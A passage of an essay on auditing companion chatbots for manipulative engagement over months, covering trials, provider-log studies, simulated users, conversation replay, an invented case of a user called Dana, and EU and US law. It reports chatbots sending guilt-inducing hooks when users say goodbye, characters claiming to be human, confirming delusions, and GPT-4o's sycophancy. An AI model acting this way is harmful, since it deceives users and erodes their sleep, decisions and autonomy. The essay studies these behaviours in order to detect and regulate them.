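Another 108 people returned to the study but had stopped using the chatbot, and the researchers recorded their engagement as zero. The main results were similar without them, so this choice doesn't undermine the study. For an audit, though, the reason they stopped matters, and a zero doesn't distinguish someone who got bored and drifted away from someone who deleted the app after five failed attempts. The sample also excluded anyone who had used Character.AI for a month or less, so it missed people who tried it and quickly gave up.

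### People who were given a chatbot

Random assignment removes self-selection, so the groups should be similar at the start. But participants use the chatbot because a researcher asked them to, which may feel very different from opening an app at midnight because nobody else is awake.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika users reported a greater desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference disappeared by the end.

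Four weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had kept up the activity. Only 14 of 65 Replika users had (22%), compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). This is good evidence against the idea that a few weeks of daily contact will hook most people on a companion. But word games are a demanding comparison, since people play them daily by choice and the website rewards them for it. The result is also weak evidence about people who already wanted an AI partner. Six of the Replika users were still chatting at follow-up, and we can't tell from the study whether any of them wanted to stop.

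The trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. That would be a large effect for ten minutes of chat a day.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent socialising with people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

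People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't establish that longer use caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and not the time spent with it. People who had a bad month may have chatted more, and the researchers' adjustment for loneliness at the start doesn't rule this out. Use also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour.

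Kirk and colleagues randomised the relationship-seeking style itself, so their trial provides the strongest evidence on what that style does. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised separation distress by 6 points on a 100-point scale and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about the same amount. People also found them more engaging, but that advantage fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. After a month, there was no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way.

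The researchers measured "separation distress" by how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, which is less serious than the term suggests. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. The "dependency" profile described 23% of participants, but that figure isn't an estimate of how many became addicted. The researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether their liking and their sadness went up or down, so even slight changes could place someone in the "dependency" group.

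The conversation topic had a small effect on emotional health. At the end of the month, people who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. But the personal group did no worse than people in the other trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group did better than them. The researchers suggest that personal conversations took time away from something more beneficial. This is plausible, though they didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

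### How quickly companionship develops

An audit also has to run long enough for a relationship to form. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who used Replika or Character.AI, then invited some of them to chat once a week with a plain bot built on GPT-4.1. Of the 110 who began, 84 completed the fourth week. They rated the bot on the same 22 measures as their own companion, including attachment and signs of dependence.

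On a 7-point scale, the gap between people's attachment to the new bot and to their own companions was 0.30 in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. The researchers concluded that views of the two began to converge from the third week, but most of that convergence only reversed the widening in the second week. Nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly at the end, and people who disliked the bot may have been more likely to drop out.

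The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's life got better or worse. The study is more useful as a warning about test design. People's opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of the new bot, so an auditor who recruits experienced users will partly measure habits they formed with other companions. A single session would also have missed the dip and the recovery.

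### Taking AI away

A trial can study the AI use people choose for themselves by asking some existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 gave it up for one day. The two-week group had a larger drop in loneliness and also reported more social interactions each day. The difference in social interactions grew over the two weeks.

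This experiment is better evidence than the Character.AI surveys that ordinary AI use can displace human contact, because participants were randomly assigned to stop or continue. But those who stopped gave up all AI, including work tools, so the effect may have had little to do with companionship. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just given up AI may make a point of calling a friend. The effect on loneliness was modest, with a p-value of 0.028.

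An even more useful trial would let people keep using their usual app but switch off one pattern, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, for a random half of them. This would show the pattern's effect over several months in people who chose to use the app. To test whether two patterns amplify each other, the trial could randomly assign people to have both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A company could run this the same way it tests a new button, provided that users consented and the researchers could stop the trial if people got worse.

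### Benefits and the people an average can hide

Some of the apparent conflict between benefit and harm comes from when researchers measure the effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking versions of the AI improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones. This benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better health at the end. A study could therefore correctly report a benefit if it measured mood after one chat, or no benefit if it measured health after four weeks.

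Other benefits may not show up in a trial of the general population, because someone with plenty of friends may gain nothing from a companion that helps a housebound person. *AI Companions*, the Stanford workshop report by Hancock, Yang and colleagues, lists reduced loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, practice at social skills, and support for people who have few other options. It concludes that the net effect is still an open question. Anthropic co-organised the workshop and so had an interest in the subject, but the conclusion is consistent with the trials.

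Harm can be just as uneven. Suppose a relationship-seeking chatbot lowered the emotional health of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. About 800 of their participants used the relationship-seeking versions, so 2% would be 16 people. The Replika trial ended with 78 people in its chatbot group, which would have about a one in five chance of including nobody from such a minority.

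Guingrich and Graziano used measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health to identify a vulnerable group. The 31 people in it did not report a larger effect on their social lives than the other 47 Replika users. This is mildly reassuring, but the group was small and the exposure short. Some of the people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Trials of five or ten minutes a day provide almost no evidence about use on that scale.

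As well as averages, researchers can report the share of people in each group who got clearly worse, using a threshold set in advance. They need this figure for every group because some people get worse in any month. If 6% got worse with one version of a chatbot and 4% with another, the estimated harm would be two percentage points, even if the average user was fine.

### Which outcomes to follow

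An audit should follow outcomes that a user would recognise as a loss. Most of them require knowing what the person wanted beforehand.

| Outcome | What to measure | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes past the point when the user meant to stop, and any lost sleep | Total minutes |
| Spending | Money spent beyond the user's own budget, and purchases they regret | Whether they subscribed |
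| Disclosure | Private facts that the task didn't require | How comfortable they felt about sharing |
| Contact with other people | Hours with friends and family, before and during use | How lonely users are compared with non-users |
| Ability to stop | Attempts to log off, cut down or cancel, and how many succeed | Whether they still use the app |
| Changed decisions | The choice they made, compared with their earlier preference or with the choices of people who used a neutral version | How often they followed the chatbot's advice |

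Total time is an unreliable substitute for a measure of harm, even though companies record it automatically. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people with the engaging voice spent the most time with ChatGPT, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at the same amount of use, they were less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. Because the voice probably increased use, this comparison doesn't capture its full effect, but it does show that a minute of one kind of chat isn't equivalent to a minute of another. Zhang and colleagues also argue against judging companions by time spent, because a product can succeed on that measure while displacing people's friends.

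Measuring one outcome can't show how the others changed either. In the same OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. An audit that measured only loneliness would have found the personal conversations worse and missed the lower dependence.

People's own accounts of how a chatbot has affected them are useful but can disagree with other measures. In the Replika trial, participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had done more good for their relationships, but their scores on a separate social health scale did not show the same pattern. They may have noticed something the scale missed, or they may simply have liked the chatbot.

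Several of the long-term studies measured loneliness and contact with other people, but none reported what users spent. People in Kirk and colleagues' study rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, but that rating doesn't show what they actually revealed. The best evidence on whether chatbots change people's decisions still comes from short experiments. In one, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, warnings that users could dismiss made them less likely to follow a chatbot's steering.

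In an audit of prolonged engagement, users' ability to stop deserves the most attention because users set the goal themselves, so the auditor doesn't have to decide how much chatting is good for them. An auditor could ask people each week whether they had tried to cut down, then compare their answers with the app's record of when they logged off and came back. Someone who chats for only 20 minutes a night would be a possible case of harm if they had promised themselves each time that they wouldn't.

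## Building a record that can be checked and used as proof

Someone who promises themselves an early night and keeps chatting may have a problem, or may just be enjoying the conversation. To hold a company responsible, an auditor needs to know what the chatbot did, what caused that behaviour and what difference it made to the user, which takes more than one kind of evidence.

### Five sources of evidence

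| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | Default behaviour, in a form another team can repeat | Anything that depends on a long private history |
| Simulated users | The chatbot's replies over many long conversations | Whether a real person would have given in |
| Donated chats | What happened to real people | People who don't donate, and the hidden parts of the chatbot's input |
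| Provider logs | Rare behaviour, and how common it is | The user's life outside the chat |
| Internal documents | What the company wanted and what it knew | Why the chatbot sent a particular message |

Scripted tests can be very simple. In November 2026 Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked companion characters whether they were human and kept dated screenshots of the answers. Five of the seven characters said they were, or mostly were. Some were playing roles, and a user who chooses to talk to Oscar Wilde is unlikely to be fooled. But two characters on the same app, Nastia, gave opposite answers, and one of them claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". The screenshots prove that characters make such claims, but Phillips reports only one or two answers per character, which is too few to show how often.

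Donated chats come from people with real histories, but donors choose what to share, and the files usually lack the system prompt. In the EU, data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so a donor can ask for stored memory notes as well as the visible conversation.

Internal documents are the best evidence of purpose, as the FTC's case against Amazon showed. For a chatbot, the useful ones are the system prompt, the instructions given to people who rate replies, the goals used in training, and the results of tests on users. Outsiders rarely see any of these without a lawsuit or a leak.

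A company can also transfer the evidence it holds. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips warns that its enormous store of intimate conversations could be sold or licensed. This is mainly a privacy problem, but it also means auditors should ask early for the relevant records to be kept.

### What a company can find in its own logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of provider logs in this area. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values.

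A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only statistics and grouped summaries. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation was rated "severe" for distorting reality if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

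Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Logs matter because severe cases are rare. By a rule of thumb (3 divided by the share of conversations affected), an outside auditor would need to read about 3,900 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one severe case, while Anthropic had over a thousand such cases in its logs.

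The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that users had taken actions they didn't recognise as their own. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot.

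For a temporal audit, the biggest limitation is that privacy rules restricted the team to single transcripts. They argue, plausibly, that small instances of disempowerment compound over time, but they could not follow one person from chat to chat, so they could see change only within a conversation. Distortions of reality usually escalated as the conversation went on, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level.

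The ratings are also less precise than they seem. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. I would trust the order of magnitude and the differences between topics more than the exact figures. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but the team published its rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own logs.

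Logs are also weak evidence about causes. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out that month, but the people giving feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

### How closely simulated users match people

An auditor can use a simulated user to keep a conversation going so that the chatbot reaches realistic situations. It is harder to use one to predict how a person would react, for instance whether guilt would have kept them talking.

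*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gives good reason to doubt the second use. It tested dark patterns on AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. People also attempted the tasks. The table shows how often each pattern worked as intended on the websites the researchers built.

| Pattern | People | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as a pre-ticked extra | 54.5% | 62.5% |
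| Obstruction | 44.0% | 95.9% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 65.0% |
| Misdirection, such as a guilt-inducing "no" button | 23.3% | 50.9% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% |
| Social proof, such as "20 people are viewing this" | 17.7% | 88.6% |

The agent was more susceptible than people to every dark pattern tested, but the gap ranged from 8 to 71 percentage points, so an auditor couldn't correct for it by scaling all the results down equally. The patterns also ranked differently, with social proof the least effective on people but the second most effective on GPT-5. These agents were working for a user rather than pretending to be one, and the models date from 2025, so this is indirect evidence about simulated users. It is still a strong reason not to assume that a language model gives in where a person would.

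A simulated user's instructions also affect how it behaves. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the simulated user never conceded a point because the researchers had told it not to. If an auditor tells a simulated user to be lonely and trusting, it may act like a caricature of a lonely person, and the chatbot's replies may then differ from those it would give a real one.

One way to check whether simulated users respond as people do is to repeat an experiment that already has a human result. In the farewell study, hinting at "one more thing" kept people talking for longer than guilt did. If simulated users stay longer for the guilt, auditors shouldn't use them to estimate which tactics work, though they might still be adequate for finding out which tactics the chatbot uses.

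### Replaying a conversation

Replay can answer a question that logs can't, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different. It works like this:

1. Save the full conversational state at one point, for instance just before the chatbot answers a goodbye.
2. Make two copies and change one thing in the second. The auditor might delete a memory note, or replace a guilt-inducing reply with a plain "goodnight".
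3. Generate the continuation many times from each copy.
4. Have people label the results without knowing which copy each came from.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in the two branches.

If the auditor is counting hooks,

effect of the change = P(hook | changed state) − P(hook | original state)

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the change raises the rate of hooks from 20% to 60%, about 20 runs of each branch give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it raises the rate from 20% to 30%, the auditor needs about 290 runs of each branch for the same chance of detecting it.

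After changing a memory note, the auditor only has to look at the next reply. Changing an earlier reply is harder because the user's later messages responded to the original wording. The auditor has to discard everything after that reply and have a simulated user continue the conversation from both the original and the edited version, so any unrealistic habits of the simulated user may affect the result.

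Cuvin and colleagues did something similar with websites. They built 600 tasks in two versions, with and without the dark pattern, and gave each agent ten attempts at every task. Without the pattern, the agents completed 98.7–100% of tasks and never reached the unwanted outcome, so the patterns almost certainly caused the failures. The researchers also collected 100 dark patterns from real websites, but they had no pattern-free versions of those because they couldn't change other people's sites.

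An auditor outside a companion company has the same difficulty. Replay requires access to the stored memory, the system prompt and a fixed model version, and a company can update its app without telling anyone. Some developers sell access to dated versions of their models, but a test on one of these leaves out the app's prompt and memory, so it is evidence about the model and not the product.

The auditor can alternate between the branches, so that an unannounced update affects both. They can also start by running two identical copies. If the results clearly differ, something outside the saved state is affecting the replies, and the real comparison isn't ready to run.

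Replaying a conversation can't show what the user would have done. If the chatbot uses fewer hooks to keep the user talking when the conversation is replayed without the memory note, that proves the note made the chatbot more clingy, but not that the user would have gone to bed on time.

Privacy also limits what an auditor can replay, because the most informative histories are also the most intimate. A user may consent to the replay of their conversations, but the people they discussed, such as a boyfriend or a boss, haven't. Changing names is usually harmless, but removing an illness or a bereavement may remove what the chatbot was responding to. It is probably best for the company to run the replay on its own systems to the auditor's specification and hand over only the labels and totals, while an independent observer checks that it ran the right test. Otherwise, the auditor has to write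 an artificial history modelled on real ones, which may be less convincing.

### What to write down

The table gives a minimum record for each of the audit's three levels. The right-hand column gives an example using Dana, an invented user of an invented companion called Sol. Dana has told the auditor that she wants to stop chatting by 11 p.m.

| Level | What to record | Dana's entry |
|---|---|---|
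| Turn | The exact words and the time | Day 17, 23:02. Dana: "Night, Sol." Sol: "Wait, I worked something out about your sister." |
| Turn | What the user was trying to do | Leave; first goodbye of the night |
| Turn | The label, the words that support it, and who applied it | Hook; "Wait, I worked something out"; two annotators agreed |
| Turn | What the software had to work with | Model version B; memory note "worries about her sister" |
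| Turn | Any innocent explanation | She had mentioned her sister at 22:40 |
| Session | Start, intended end and actual end | 22:15, 23:00 and 23:24 |
| Session | Attempts to leave, and the reply to each | Two; a hook, then a plain goodnight |
| Session | Offers, spending and requests for private facts | One offer to upgrade, declined |
| Session | The user's view the next morning | "Stayed up later than I wanted" |
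| Service | Defaults and notifications | Notifications on by default; one at 21:50 most nights |
| Service | Changes to the model, persona or memory | Version B replaced version A on day 15 |
| Service | Routes for paying, cancelling and deleting data | Two taps to subscribe, seven to cancel |
| Service | What the company measures and trains for | Auditor asked; no answer |

Auditors can easily leave out the line for innocent explanations. Filling it in makes them consider the company's best argument, which its lawyers will raise later, while the context is fresh.

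After four weeks, Dana's record looks like this:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A | A | B | B |
| Memory notes about Dana | 4 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Nights with a goodbye | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| First goodbyes that drew a hook | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| All goodbyes | 6 | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Minutes past 11 p.m. | 15 | 20 | 110 | 125 |
| Mornings when she said she had stayed too long | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

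Hooks followed 2 of the 11 first goodbyes of the night in the first fortnight and 10 of 14 in the second. The count leaves out later goodbyes on the same night because a hook tends to prompt another goodbye, which would inflate the number of chances to send a hook.

The timing suggests that the new model version is the cause, but Sol had also collected many more notes about Dana by then. Suppose the company agrees to replay the goodbye on day 17 with both model versions, with and without the notes, 100 times per combination. The table gives the number of hooks.

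| | Without memory notes | With memory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 15 | 20 |
| Version B | 22 | 64 |

The notes alone add 5 hooks, and the new version alone adds 7. Together they add 49, so the amplification formula gives a surplus of 49 − (5 + 7) = 37. The new version is mainly a problem for users it has notes on. A tester with a fresh account would have seen hooks rise only from 15 to 22 and probably concluded that the update made little difference.

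The replay doesn't show whether the hooks caused Dana to lose sleep. She may have been more worried about her sister in those weeks and wanted to talk. Her morning comments are evidence against that explanation, and the auditor could also compare the nights with a hook to the nights without one, but data from one user isn't enough to establish the cause.

For others to trust the record as proof, the auditor should define the labels before reading the conversations, and keep the harmless ones as well as the bad. A simple way to make changes to the original files detectable is to compute a hash of each one, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the hashes with a third party on the day of the recording.

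### Responsibility for a pattern nobody wrote

Suppose the replay shows conclusively that Sol's hooks come from training. Then no employee wrote "Wait, I worked something out about your sister." Whether that line can be a dark pattern depends on whether the definition requires intent.

Cuvin and colleagues say a dark pattern must be manipulative, intentional and embedded in the interface. Intent distinguishes it from clumsy design. The requirement is reasonable because without it, any confusing menu that happens to make money could be given the same label as a deliberate trick, and the label would lose most of its force.

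The two tests from Mathur and colleagues depend only on how a design affects the user's choices and information. They are much easier to apply than a test of intent, because an auditor can read a message but can't observe what the person who approved the training run intended.

Cuvin and colleagues insist on intent, but in practice they didn't establish it either. They used 100 patterns that a language model had flagged on live websites and people had confirmed, apparently without evidence of what the sites' owners intended. A language model generated their 600 artificial patterns. If researchers have to infer intent from how a page looks and works, requiring it does little to help them identify patterns.

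Consumer law in the United States mostly judges a design by its effects. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, explains that a design can be unlawfully deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even by accident. The paper also describes how a company can mislead people by accident when it tests two versions of a page and keeps the one that more people accept. If that version won because its swapped "yes" and "no" buttons confused people, a team that looks only at the totals may never notice.

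Training on user approval is the same process on a far larger scale, and it went wrong publicly in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering. OpenAI wrote that May that the model had endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

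Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted a sycophantic chatbot, and the quick withdrawal supports that. If dark patterns require intent, this wasn't one. But people made the decisions that led to it, including the choice of the new signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, while the standard evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

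I think auditors should leave intent out of the label and consider it when deciding on blame. An auditor can record that the chatbot flattered users whether or not anyone planned it. How severely to judge the company depends on what it knew and when. OpenAI could plausibly say in April 2025 that it hadn't foreseen the result. A company that did the same today would have a much weaker excuse, partly because of that episode and partly because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. An auditor's findings also weaken the excuse, because once the auditor has sent Dana's record to the company behind Sol, the company knows about any further hooks of this kind.

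Even this may ask too much of regulators. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that requiring proof of how a consumer was deceived would put an "impossible burden of proof" on agencies when machines create the deception and tailor it to each person. Replay reduces that burden, but only if the company cooperates or a court compels it to.

### What the laws require

The table summarises the main laws and proposals on manipulative chatbots as they stand in December 2026.

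| Law | Status | What someone has to show | Can it reach a pattern spread over months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | A manipulative technique that distorts a decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Yes, but the harm is hard to prove |
| EU Digital Services Act, rule on design | In force | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs free and informed decisions | In principle, but it seldom covers private chats |
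| California's companion law | In force since January 2026 | A breach of a specific duty, and an injury that results from it | Only as a series of separate breaches |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A missing notice or safety protocol | Only as a series of separate breaches |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to distort their economic behaviour | Probably |
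| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Features likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Yes |

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". For the ban to apply, the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require significant harm.

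The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, although the phrase "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't necessary. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's aims, a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance by gaming human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still interpret "purposefully" more strictly. The recitals also cover people who notice a technique but can't resist it, so open pleading by a companion chatbot isn't automatically exempt.

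The recital on vulnerability is the most useful text for patterns that last months, because it mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time". An auditor could therefore add up many small effects, but the total would still have to be significant. Dana's 235 minutes over two weeks, about 17 minutes a night, would probably not be enough, though lost sleep that made her ill might be.

Lawyers are unsure how far the Act's bans on manipulative and exploitative practices apply to companions. Scannell, in *Life imitates art with AI companions*, answers the question of whether the Act covers them with "Yes. Well, no. Well. Kind of. Maybe." It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a "specific social situation". The EU finalised amendments to the Act in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, but the bans were still in place that October. That month, Roeingh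 (2026) pointed out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that they were not written with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces without requiring proof of harm, but it applies only to online platforms, which are services that spread users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description, although an app with a public library of user-made characters might. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out a second gap, that Article 25 excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law. Those laws cover much of what a company does to its customers.

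The Act's rules on data may be more useful to an auditor. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Such requests could in theory supply the linked, months-long records that outsiders lack, but smaller companion apps fall below the threshold.

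California and New York both define AI companions by how they interact with users over time. California's law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains. New York's definition includes remembering earlier sessions and asking unprompted questions about emotions. An auditor's long record would be good evidence that a general assistant meets these definitions.

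The duties are much narrower. In California, an operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. New York requires a similar protocol, and operators there must notify users at the start of an interaction and every three hours afterwards that the companion isn't human. None of these duties forbids a companion from begging, although Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes preventing harmful manipulation as one of the New York law's aims.

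A three-hour reminder can also miss prolonged use. Someone who chats with a companion for 40 minutes five times a day spends more than three hours with it but may never see a reminder. The notices are still worth auditing, especially alongside what the character says. If a banner reads "AI" while the character claims to be human, the auditor should save both.

California and New York also differ in who can enforce the law. In California, a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. To sue there, Dana would have to tie an injury to a missing notice, but her complaint is about the hooks. In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case.

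Both states can also use their general consumer-protection laws, which aren't limited to notices. If Sol had worked out nothing about Dana's sister, the hook was a false statement that kept a customer on the service. A farewell like "I'll miss you" is harder to challenge as deception under these laws, because most adults know they are talking to a program. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and Phillips compares the allegations to Kentucky's earlier claim that Character.ai had subjected residents to an uncontrolled experiment. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

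### The European proposals

The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, so companies wouldn't have to comply before the end of 2027 even if it passed immediately.

The Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which remains in force until then. It would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act, because its Article 10 applies to any business with an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. The Commission could also add new patterns to a list of banned ones without new legislation.

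The proposal's definition of a "transactional decision" may be its most important provision for long conversations. EU consumer law protects these decisions, and according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal states that they include continuing to use a service. Every time a hook persuaded Dana to stay, it would have influenced a protected decision, even though she bought nothing. Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of how the existing directive is now interpreted, so a lawyer could already try the argument.

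A leaked draft listed ten banned patterns, including constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they have already made, as Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported two days before publication. This would aptly describe a companion that answers repeated goodbyes with more questions, and it is one of the few legal definitions that require a sequence of messages to prove. The draft also included specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The wording may have changed before publication.

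The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, deals with companions more directly. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and Roeingh notes that this would apply to general chatbots too. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions.

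The word "likely" would let a regulator act before children had become dependent. But someone would have to predict dependence from a chatbot's behaviour, and Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the closest existing example of such a test, but its participants were adults, and researchers could hardly assign children at random to a version they expect to be harmful. Regulators would probably have to use simulated children to study the chatbot's behaviour and records of real children to study its effects.
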